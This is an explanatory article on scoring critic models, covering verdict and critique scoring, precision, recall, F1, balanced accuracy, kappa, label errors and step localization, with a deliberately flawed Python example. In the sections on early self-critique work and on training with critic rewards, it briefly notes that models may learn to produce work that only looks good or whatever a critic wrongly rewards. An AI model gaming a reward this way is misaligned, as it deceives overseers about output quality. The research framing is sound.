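# Evaluating Critic Models: How to Score Verdicts and Critiques

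## What a critic model produces and what can be scored

A critic model is a language model that reads a piece of work, usually by another model, judges its quality, and explains the judgment. The work is called the *response*, and it can be an answer to a question, a proof, or a piece of code. The judgment is the *verdict*, and the explanation is the *critique*. A verdict can be a word such as "correct" or "flawed", a score, or a preference between two responses. Critics make mistakes, so anyone who relies on one needs to know how good it is. Checking a verdict takes one comparison with a known answer, but a critique is harder to check because a single paragraph can mix a serious flaw, a quibble, and a flaw the critic made up.

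The simplest critic receives a question and a response and returns text. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes one such critic, CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that quotes passages of a program and comments on each. In one example, CriticGPT comments on a function that should open files only inside a single directory. The comment contains at least three claims: comparing the beginning of the file path is insecure, a user could get around the check with symbolic links or a similarly named directory, and a particular library function would be safer. Each separately checkable claim is a *point*.

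Other critics receive more input and produce more output. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the proof checker receives a problem, a proof and a rubric (written grading rules). It summarizes the issues it finds, then assigns a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works with generative reward models, critics that read two responses to the same question, compare them in writing and pick the better one.

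The word "critic" has another meaning in reinforcement learning, the training of models by reward. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses it for a model that estimates how much reward is still to come at each position in a text. That kind of critic outputs numbers without explanations.

### The first self-critiquing models

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI started the present line of work in 2022 with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They worried that people who rate model outputs overlook flaws, so a model that learns from those ratings may learn to produce work that merely looks good. They fine-tuned language models on human-written critiques of summaries, each summary covering one aspect of a longer passage. The same models also learned a yes-or-no task called "critiqueability", which was to judge whether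 an answer contains a flaw. The verdict and the critique were therefore separate outputs from the beginning. The critique task required the model to find fault even with a perfect summary, so only the critiqueability score could indicate that a summary had no flaws.

In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI tested critiques by asking people to write as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw eight model-written critiques first. The assisted group found about 50% more flaws, but people who see eight suggestions may accept bad ones. OpenAI therefore had some writers plant a hard-to-detect flaw in a summary and later check whether other people had caught it. Assistance raised the catch rate from 27% to 45%. The same writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, which suggests that most of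 the extra criticisms were valid. The task was easy, though, and OpenAI noted that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could describe the flaws. The models were better at telling good from bad, and the researchers found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in larger models. A model can therefore recognize that an answer is bad without usefully explaining why. A test that measures only recognition will overstate how well such a model explains flaws.

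### Three uses

People put critics to work in three main ways, and each leans on a different part of the output.

A system needs little more than the critic's verdict to filter responses. A model generates several candidates, the critic scores them, and the system keeps the best. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), this selection raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, and by 18.5 and 21.3 points on the mathematics competitions AIME and HMMT. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, observe that such systems usually use the ranking and discard the feedback. Their method uses the feedback to write repaired candidates, and it can recover a correct solution even when every candidate in the first pool was wrong.

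Shao and colleagues also combine the two. For a hard problem, their system starts with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It keeps the proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its critiques, favoring those that report a problem. It then writes a new proof from each pair. The search runs for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passes all 64 checks. A false point in a critique does more damage here than in plain filtering, because the system may change a correct step when it writes the next proof.

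The second use, and the original one, is to help people find flaws, so the output that matters is the critique. When McAleese and colleagues asked paid contractors to review code, the median review took around fifty minutes, and both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the deliberately inserted bugs than the contractors did. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

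*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 a later OpenAI code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside the company. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. That is decent evidence that the comments are useful but weaker evidence that they are correct, since a programmer may change a line just to satisfy a reviewer, or leave a real bug for later.

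The third use of a critic is to train another model. The critic's score becomes the reward, so the other model learns to produce responses that the critic rates highly. Shao and colleagues trained their proof writer this way. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) used a trained critic's scores as the only reward and ran no experiments during training to check the results. Performance on two machine-learning research tasks generally rose as training went on. The risk is that the other model will also learn to produce whatever the critic wrongly rewards.

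### Why early benchmarks scored only the verdict

The first benchmarks ignored critiques, despite their importance, because verdicts are easier to score. To score a verdict, an evaluator needs only a *label*, meaning the verdict taken as true. For many tasks, a program can produce the label by comparing a numerical answer with the known one or running code against its unit tests. Judging a critique requires a person who understands the response, or another model whose judgment then needs checking. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that early test sets for translation and summarization measured how closely a model's numerical scores followed human scores, and that later test sets used the same approach for reasoning and code.

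A critic can guess the right verdict without producing a sound critique, because a verdict usually has only two possible values. Random guessing would get half of a balanced test set right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this objection about preferences between two responses in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, and it applies equally to verdicts of "correct" and "flawed". In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models analyze a response before giving a verdict, but scored only the verdict, on the ground that earlier studies had found that correct final answers and correct reasoning go together. Those studies concerned models answering questions, where wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right number by luck.

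### Precision, recall and F1

Most methods for scoring the critique itself use three measures from the study of search engines. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 letters, 10 of them about a lawsuit. A search returns 6 letters, 4 of them about the lawsuit. *Precision* is the share of the returned letters that are relevant, 4 out of 6, or 0.67. *Recall* is the share of the relevant letters that the search returned, 4 out of 10, or 0.40.

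The general formulas use three counts. True positives (TP) are relevant items that the search returned, false positives (FP) are irrelevant items that it returned, and false negatives (FN) are relevant items that it missed.

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. In the example, TP is 4, FP is 2 and FN is 6, so F1 is 0.50. It is meant to stop a system from scoring well by doing well on one measure and giving up the other. A search that returns all 1,000 letters has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. The ordinary average of the two is 0.505, while F1 is 0.02.

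The measures apply to critics at two levels. For verdicts, the items are whole responses, and the critic must identify the flawed ones. A false positive is a *false rejection*, a correct response that the critic calls flawed, and a false negative is a *false acceptance*, a flawed response that the critic calls correct.

For critiques, the items are points. The evaluator first needs a *reference critique*, the list of points that a good critique of the response should contain. *Clause-level recall* is the share of those points that the critic also makes. *Clause-level precision* is the share of the critic's own points that are true. Unlike in the archive example, a critic may make a true point that is missing from the reference list. Some papers count such a point as correct, and others count only points that match the list, so the same critique can have two different precisions.

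Li and colleagues use a third version, in which they mark each point of a rubric as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique. Precision is the number matched divided by the number matched or incorrect, and recall is the number matched divided by all the points in the rubric. If a critique matches three of five points, omits one and misstates one, precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.67. Under this formula, a false claim about something outside the rubric doesn't lower any of these scores. Precision figures from different papers may not be comparable, because their denominators can count different things.

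How far a critic should favor catching mistakes over avoiding false alarms depends on its use. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a checker used in training should catch as many potential mistakes as possible and may be over-sensitive, whereas a reviewer for programmers has to avoid false alarms or they will stop using it. They define a comment's value as the chance that it is right times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm.

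Suppose a correct comment saves the programmer 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment that is 90% likely to be right then saves an average of 54 − 10 − 2 = 42 minutes. One that is 20% likely to be right loses an average of 14 minutes (12 − 10 − 16 = −14). A comment saves time on average only if it is more than 37.5% likely to be right.

### Three critiques of one function

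McAleese and colleagues ask whether a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim is better than one that raises only two minor quibbles about the same program. The first critique is arguably more useful, even though it is partly wrong. A slightly larger example, invented for illustration, lets us quantify the comparison. The function below should average a list of sensor readings and write the result to a log file.

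```python
def average_readings(readings, log_path):
    """Return the median of the sensor readings."""
    log = open(log_path, "a")
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(readings) - 1):
        readings[i] = float(readings[i])
        total += readings[i]
    mean = total / len(readings)
    log.write(f"{mean}\n")
    return mean
```

The reference critique lists four flaws. The loop stops before the last reading, which is fatal because the function returns 10 instead of 20 for readings of 10, 20 and 30. The function also crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero, and it never closes its log file. Its description is misleading because it says the function returns a median.

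The function has two more real flaws that the list leaves out. It converts the readings in place, which changes the caller's list, and it accepts invalid readings without warning, so an error code such as −999 is included in the average.

Three critics read the function, and all three give the verdict "flawed". Their critiques contain these points:

| Point | Status | Critique A | Critique B | Critique C |
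|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the last reading | Listed, fatal | Yes | Yes | – |
| Crashes on an empty list | Listed | Yes | Yes | – |
| Never closes its file | Listed | – | Yes | – |
| Has a misleading description | Listed | – | Yes | Yes |
| Alters the caller's list | True, unlisted | – | Yes | – |
| Accepts invalid readings silently | True, unlisted | – | Yes | – |
| Overwrites earlier log entries | False | – | Yes | Yes |
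| Fails on negative readings | False | – | Yes | Yes |
| Drops the decimals when dividing | False | – | Yes | – |
| Counts the first reading twice | False | – | Yes | – |
| **Number of points** | | **2** | **10** | **3** |

A hurried reviewer might believe the false points. For instance, the function does open an existing log file, but the "a" in that line makes it add to the end of the file.

The label for this function is "flawed", so all three verdicts are correct and verdict scoring gives all three critics full marks. A programmer who acts on critique A fixes the wrong average and the crash. With critique B, the programmer can fix everything, but only after investigating four problems that do not exist. With critique C, the programmer rewrites the description, investigates two problems that do not exist, and releases a function that still returns 10 for readings of 10, 20 and 30.

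## Choosing responses and writing reference critiques

Like the averaging function example, each item in a test set for critics has a response, a label and, if the evaluator wants to score explanations, a reference critique. Every later score depends on which responses go into the set and what the annotators write about them.

### Matching flawed and correct responses

The set needs correct responses as well as flawed ones, because otherwise a critic that calls everything flawed would get full marks. Apart from correctness, the two groups should differ as little as possible. If most of the flawed responses answer hard problems and most of the correct ones answer easy problems, a critic can score well by judging how hard the problem is and ignoring the response.

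One remedy is to take correct and wrong responses from the same problem. For each problem, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, sampled 64 responses from each of 15 models and kept eight per model, half with the right final answer and half with a wrong one where the samples allowed it. Critics rejected more correct responses on harder problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong ones they caught. The critics often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and their own solutions were more likely to be wrong on hard problems.

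Some of those rejections may have been justified, though, because Zhou and colleagues labeled responses by their final answers, and faulty reasoning can reach a right answer. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, half with right final answers and half with wrong ones. Among the solutions with right answers, the experts found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest, Olympiad-level problems. On hard problems, a right final answer is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning is sound.

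Solution length can also help a critic guess the label. In the competition problems that Zheng and colleagues took from the MATH dataset, 17.8% of flawed solutions had ten or more steps, compared with 8.9% of correct ones. A critic that tends to call long solutions flawed would score somewhat better even if it couldn't find the errors. An evaluator can measure this effect by scoring a simple rule, such as "ten steps or more means flawed", alongside the critics.

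### Where the flaws come from

People can insert flaws by hand, as they did with bugs for McAleese and colleagues. A program or model can also alter correct work automatically, which is called mutation. Alternatively, the evaluator can collect natural errors, which models make without being prompted to fail.

When evaluators insert a flaw themselves, they know exactly what it is. In a typical set-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used a model to insert five errors of different types into each of 30 documents. The record for each error gives its location, the original text, the severity and the correct answer, which together supply most of the reference critique. But the reference covers only planted errors, so a critic's precision score drops when it reports a real flaw that was already in the document.

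Mutating a correct response takes little effort, but some mutations don't introduce an error. For example, changing `total = 0` to `total = 0.0` in the averaging function does no harm. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends checking that each inserted error is an error and not an acceptable variation. It also recommends inserting subtler errors. A critic can spot a flipped sign without understanding the physics, because it usually contradicts the next line. The critic does need to know the physics to catch a formula used outside the conditions where it holds, if the algebra that follows is consistent with it.

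Simple mutants tend to be too easy to catch. On the same hardware designs, the AI reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* (2026) missed 28 of 504 bugs written by models but only 9 of 504 mutants. A critic's score also depends on the mix of flaws. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports a test with 100 errors planted across ten papers and split evenly among several categories. All the systems struggled with omissions, and nobody knows what share of the errors in real papers are omissions. A critic that catches 90% of calculation errors and 40% of omissions would score 65% on an even mix of the two, but only 50% if four out of five errors were omissions.

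Natural errors are realistic, but how hard they are to catch depends on which model made them. Zhou and colleagues found that one critic, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 17% of those by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, while stronger models tend to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, which leaves fewer visible signs. A test set of natural errors therefore goes out of date as models improve, and its responses should come from the models whose work the critic will review.

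Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium*, a study of tests for detecting false statements by models, that a score describes a detector together with a test set, and that scores from different sets are often not comparable. To learn how much the source of the flaws matters, an evaluator has to use the same problems for each source. *OptArgus* (2026) builds its clean, inserted and natural sets from the same 484 verified formulations of optimization problems. The natural set contains 13 models' attempts at each one, 6,292 in total. If a critic does worse on the natural set than on the inserted one, a difference in topic can't be the reason.

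### The first error or every error

Zheng and colleagues asked their experts to give only the number of the earliest step that contains an error in each solution, or −1 if there is none. Stopping at the first error makes sense because experts can usually agree on where it is, but could disagree about whether each later step is also an error. For example, if step 3 finds that x is 2 when it should be 3, the later steps may follow the rules of algebra perfectly and still be wrong.

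Even this was difficult for annotators who had doctoral-level expertise, had passed an examination and could see a reference solution. Three of them judged each solution, and Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth if needed to get three who agreed. They discarded the solution if no three agreed, which happened about 30% of the time. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the hardest cases, a problem medical researchers call spectrum bias. The US Food and Drug Administration warns in its guidance on diagnostic tests that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use.

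First-error annotation works well for a chain of reasoning, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, but poorly for code. The first flaw in the averaging function is the word "median" in its description, which is the least harmful of the four flaws listed. Scoring critiques only on the first flaw would give critique C credit for mentioning the description and give critique A none, even though critique A finds the fatal bug.

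For code, essays and most other long responses, annotators need to list every flaw they can find and grade its severity. AdvancedMathBench did this even for mathematics. Each grade should be defined. For example, "fatal" could mean that the response fails at its main task, and "minor" that a reader could fix the flaw without changing anything else. Without definitions, two annotators can agree about every flaw and still disagree about whether the response counts as flawed. A full list takes more expert time, and no one can be sure it is complete, so first-error labels are better when the evaluator needs only verdicts and error locations for long derivations.

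### Who writes the reference critique

The number of a faulty step does not explain the fault, so someone has to write down the points a critique should make. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful procedure for writing a related kind of list, the requirements that a good response should meet. Two annotators each wrote between two and ten yes-or-no items after seeing only the instruction, so that they could not tailor the items to a response they preferred. A senior reviewer then merged the lists and kept the items that had consensus.

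To adapt this to reference critiques, the writers must see the response but should not see the critiques under test. The reviewer should also check a flaw that only one expert noticed instead of dropping it, because experts can easily miss a real flaw.

Having a model write the list saves money but makes the list worse. In the RubricBench experiments, models picking the better of two responses were 27 percentage points less accurate with model-written lists than with human-written ones. The models handled explicit instructions well but often missed unstated requirements, such as including places to rest on a walking tour for elderly people.

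A model's list of flaws can be an unreliable reference. In *CLAIMCHECK* (2025), models listed weaknesses of claims in scientific papers, and more than 80% of these differed from the weaknesses that the expert reviewers had raised. A different weakness may still be real, but many were generic, and a generic point makes a poor reference because almost any critique will seem to match it. A critic may also overlook the same flaws as the model that wrote the list, and its recall won't drop for missing them.

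### When the label is wrong

Experts miss flaws too, so some flawed responses enter the test set labeled "correct". Suppose 200 responses carry that label and 10 of them are flawed. A perfect critic rejects those 10 and accepts the other 190, so its measured false rejection rate is 10/200, or 5%, although it made no mistakes. A worse critic might reject only 2 of the 10 flawed responses and 4 of the 190 sound ones. Its measured rate is 6/200, or 3%, so it appears better than the perfect critic.

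In general, let *e* be the share of mislabeled responses among those labeled correct, *d* the share of these that the critic rejects, and *r* its true false rejection rate on the sound ones. Then:

measured false rejection rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

A better critic has a higher *d*, so label error does most damage to the scores of the best critics.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) came across this problem in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* while testing "pessimistic" verification, which checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check reports an error. In their preferred version, the critic checks the whole proof first, then each half, then smaller pieces. They tested it on IMO-GradingBench, 1,000 solutions to Olympiad-level problems with grades from human experts, and counted a proof as correct only if it had received all 7 points.

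By the labels, the method had a cost. With GPT-5-mini as the critic, the false rejection rate rose from 8.3% for a single check to 15.0%. Huang and colleagues then read a number of the apparent false rejections by four critics and sorted them by what the critic had found:

| What the critic had found | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
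| Minor error | 1 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| No real error | 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Rejections reviewed** | **20** | **20** | **20** | **10** |

Of the 50 "false" rejections from the three stronger critics, 27 pointed to critical errors that the annotators had missed, while 18 of the weakest critic's 20 were baseless. If the 20 cases for GPT-5-mini were typical, about half of the rejections counted in its 15% were correct. Rejections based on minor errors are harder to classify, but they were still mistakes by the standard in the instructions, which told critics to accept proofs whose only problems were small and easy to fix.

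Huang and colleagues concluded that such benchmarks are no longer reliable for the strongest models. They had GPT-5 label proofs for a new set of university-level problems and used that set to evaluate only weaker critics. This restriction is sensible because a critic better than GPT-5 would be marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with GPT-5.

Evaluators also raise the share of wrong labels when they keep only the items that models fail. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents this pattern for image recognition. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and models disagree with 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. A "hard" subset made of the disagreements contains 45 wrong labels and 95 right ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 32%.

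### Auditing the labels

Items where a model's verdict contradicts the label are still the obvious place to look for wrong labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, audited 1,749 test items for models that decide whether a document supports a statement. Four models judged every item, and at least one contradicted the label on about 40% of them. Three further model-based checks removed cases with incomplete or illogical explanations, which left 344 for people to read. Two annotators examined each explanation and noted anything debatable. They classed 117 items as mislabeled, 159 as ambiguous and only 68 as model errors.

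After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and set aside the ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small specialized model, fell from second place to fifth among nine. This ranking excludes the four models that had flagged items, because an audit that starts from a model's own objections tends to favor that model.

Agreement among independent solutions can also suggest that the answer key is wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) recommends checking the key when several separately written programs agree with each other but not with the key, although the programs may share a mistake. The audit behind that advice found 28 defects in the automatic checker, all but one of which had initially been blamed on the model.

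Rechecking only the disagreements introduces a bias of its own. In the FDA's example, a new medical test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A definitive test shows that the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements. If researchers correct the older test's results to match, agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about 7 of the 211 people on whom they agreed, and nobody rechecked those. The new test was right about only 212 people, or 96.4%. Correcting only the disagreements can never lower the agreement, and even settling them by coin flip would raise it. The FDA advises rechecking at least some of the agreements as well.

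Estimating a critic's error rate requires checking a random sample of the verdicts that match the labels, as well as the disagreements. Suppose a critic's verdicts differ from the labels on 30 of 400 responses, and experts side with the critic on 12 and with the label on 18. Counting only those 18 mistakes gives an error rate of 4.5%. The experts then recheck 74 of the 370 agreements, one in five, and find 2 where the critic and the label are both wrong. That suggests about 10 such cases in all, so the critic made roughly 28 mistakes, or 7%. A larger sample would give a firmer estimate, since this one extrapolates from only two cases.

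Huang and colleagues reread only rejections of proofs labeled correct, so any flawed proof that both the annotators and the critic had passed is still in the set. Their review is good evidence that the labels are unfair to strong critics, but it isn't enough to calculate a corrected score. The same caution applies to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which physicists rechecked answers that the original evaluation had marked wrong. On three benchmarks, 148 of 152 apparent model errors were actually faults in the questions, the reference solutions or the grading. But on those three and one other, the physicists saw only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any wrong answer that matched a wrong key.

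## Scoring verdicts against labels

The simplest score for a critic's verdicts is *accuracy*, the share that match their labels. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of flawed responses that the critic accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct responses that it rejects.

A useless critic can still have high accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are flawed. Critic 1 rejects everything, so it is right about all 80 flawed responses and wrong about the 20 correct ones. Critic 2 rejects 64 of the 80 flawed responses and accepts 16 of the 20 correct ones. Both are 80% accurate, but only Critic 2's verdicts help distinguish flawed responses from correct ones.

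Critics like Critic 1 occur in practice. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that a verifier in training soon drifted toward calling every solution wrong, and that training it on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) had Mistral-24B judge AI agents' attempts at 660 customer-service tasks. The model called 99% of the attempts failures. Since 596 had failed, a judge that always answered "failed" would have been 90% accurate.

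### Metrics that expose a constant verdict

Let *f* be the critic's accuracy on flawed responses and *c* its accuracy on correct ones. The false acceptance rate is then 1 − *f*, and the false rejection rate is 1 − *c*. Two metrics combine them:

balanced accuracy = (*f* + *c*) / 2

harmonic mean = 2 × *f* × *c* / (*f* + *c*)

*Cohen's kappa* compares the accuracy with the agreement expected by chance, meaning the agreement if the critic gave the same number of each verdict but assigned them at random:

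kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The last column below shows Critic 2 with the same *f* and *c* on a set where only 10 of 100 responses are flawed.

| | Critic 1, 80 flawed | Critic 2, 80 flawed | Critic 2, 10 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed responses rejected | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct responses accepted | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 72 of 90 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
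| F1 on the flawed class | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The useless critic, Critic 1, has the higher F1. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where a true positive is a flawed response that the critic rejects. Both critics make 20 errors (FP + FN), so the one with more true positives scores higher. Critic 1 scores 160/180 and Critic 2 scores 128/148. The formula does not count the 16 correct responses that Critic 2 accepts. F1 on the correct class would reverse the order, with 0 for Critic 1 and 0.62 for Critic 2.

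Kappa is zero for Critic 1 because its 80% agreement is the amount expected by chance when a critic rejects everything and 80% of the labels are "flawed". Critic 2 rejects 68 responses and accepts 32, so its chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608, and its kappa is (0.8 − 0.608)/(1 − 0.608), or 0.49. The harmonic mean is zero for Critic 1 because *c* is zero.

If an evaluator does report F1, it needs to be compared with the F1 of a critic that gives every response the same verdict. A critic that rejects everything has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of flawed responses. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested models that check whether an AI agent's work meets each item on a list of requirements. Always answering "unmet" would score 0.504 on their investment-banking tasks and 0.747 on their personal-productivity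 tasks, so a score of 0.75 is well above this baseline on the first set but almost no better than it on the second.

*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) used F1 on the flawed class and compared models with random guessing, which scored 50.8 out of 100. But 51.63% of the responses were wrong, so a critic that rejected every response would have scored about 68. Of the 15 models tested with worked examples in the prompt, only GPT-4 scored higher. Publishing the share of responses that each critic rejects would also help. Vicuna-13b rejected 22% when asked for only an answer and 4.8% when asked for an analysis first, so its verdicts depended heavily on the prompt.

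### When the share of flawed responses changes

Critic 2 is equally good in both of its columns, but F1 and kappa fall when flawed responses become rare. The reason F1 falls is precision: 64 of 68 rejections are right in one set and only 8 of 26 in the other. Acceptances move the opposite way, from 50% right to 97%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the general formula for them, in which *q* is the share of correct responses:

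precision of acceptances = *q* × *c* / (*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*))

Someone deciding whether to trust a particular verdict needs its precision at the mix of correct and incorrect responses in their own work. If the new responses are about as hard to judge, a change in that mix doesn't affect balanced accuracy or the harmonic mean, because each class accuracy is calculated only from responses in that class.

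*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to use balanced accuracy when the critic's job is to compare models. Balanced accuracy ranks critics in the same order as *Youden's J*, which is *f* + *c* − 1, and the measured gap between two models is J times the true gap. Critic 2, for example, has a J of 0.6. If 30% of one model's responses are flawed and 50% of another's, it rejects 38% of the first model's responses and 50% of the second's, so the true gap of 20 points is measured as 12. A critic with a higher J makes differences between models easier to see.

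The best metric for a judge depends on its purpose. In a case study by Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations with 133 false alarms, and Judge B caught 47 with 69 false alarms. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). They call A the right choice, which follows if the aim is to compare models. But a team that must investigate every alarm might reasonably choose B, because 41% of its alarms are correct, compared with 32% of A's.

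An evaluator who knows *f* and *c* can also correct the measured share of good responses, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains:

true share correct = (share accepted + *f* − 1) / (*f* + *c* − 1)

If Critic 2 accepts 62% of a model's responses, the estimate is 0.42/0.6, or 70%. The correction requires *f* and *c* to hold for that model's responses, and they may not. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a J of 0.18 for one judge on biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for the same judge on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. Using the judge's error rates on one model to correct both models' scores can make the worse model look better, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value.

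Zheng and colleagues call the harmonic mean the "F1 score" in ProcessBench, although it contains no precision. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) call it "balanced F1" in *Hard2Verify*, a test on competition mathematics, as do Huang and colleagues. The harmonic mean also drops sharply when a critic is much more accurate on one class of responses than on the other. On whole responses in Hard2Verify, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 0.59 and a harmonic mean of 0.34, which works out to accepting about 98% of correct responses and rejecting about 20% of flawed ones. A coin flip would score 0.50 on both metrics. Yet a rejection by GPT-4.1 is good evidence of a flaw, since it was roughly eight times as common for flawed responses as for correct ones. The harmonic mean hides this, but publishing *f* and *c* themselves would show it.

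### Locating the faulty step

In a stricter test, the critic must name the first faulty step or answer that there is none, and it gets credit on a flawed response only if it names the right step. In Hard2Verify, GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 0.90 for judging whole responses and 0.71 for locating the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.86 to 0.52, partly because of the prompt. It reached 0.66 when Pandit and colleagues asked it to judge every step and took the first step it rejected as its answer.

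If a critic flips a coin to decide whether there is an error, and then picks one of nine steps at random when it decides there is, its balanced accuracy would be only about 0.28, not the 0.50 that Pandit and colleagues treat as random. A critic that always answers "no error" scores 0.50, with a harmonic mean of 0. Llama-3.3-70B came close to this, with a balanced accuracy of 0.49 and a harmonic mean of 0.03.

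A critic can also score well by guessing where errors usually fall. In Naagarajan and Streif's agent data, always naming the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time. Most of those failures had no step that made success impossible, so the labeling rule marked the point where the agent gave up, usually the end. Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the score of the best fixed rule (always naming the first, middle or last step) from the critic's score. They choose the rule on half of the cases and score it on the other half, so that chance doesn't inflate its score. ProcessBench needs such a check too, because Zheng and colleagues found that many of its errors fall in the first few steps.

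Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, tested whether judges could detect and locate errors in the same solutions. They took 450 mathematics solutions from PRM800K, a collection with human labels for each step, and kept only those with every step marked correct. A model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the steps before it. In one task, the judge saw the solution up to that step and said whether the step followed. In the other, it saw the whole solution and named the faulty step. Each judge also did both tasks on the original solutions, which gives a false positive rate, equivalent to a false rejection rate.

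| Judge | Faulty step detected | False positives on single steps | Faulty step located exactly | False positives on whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most errors, partly because it flagged so many steps. But it had the lowest J of the three on this task, 0.65 compared with 0.82 for o4-mini, and was the worst at identifying the exact step. On whole solutions, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have balanced accuracies of 0.51 and 0.53, barely above the 0.50 of a judge that never reports an error.

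The false positive rates are much higher on whole solutions, probably because a typical solution has 13 steps and a false alarm can occur at any of them. Some of the alarms may be justified, though. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, estimates that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. The inserted errors also came from a single model and may be easier to spot than natural ones.

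Requiring an exact match to the labeled step may be too strict for a critic that helps a person, who can check the neighboring steps. When the judges reported an error, the step they named was within one step of the labeled one 73% to 76% of the time.

### Preferences, numeric scores and abstentions

For preferences between two responses, accuracy works well if the evaluator randomizes which response comes first. Both labels are then equally common, so always picking the first response gets 50%, the same as guessing. An accuracy of 75% is halfway between guessing and perfect. A stricter version shows each pair in both orders and gives credit only if the critic picks the better response both times. Guessing gets 25% on this version, and always picking the first response gets 0%. Neither version tests whether the critic notices when both responses are flawed.

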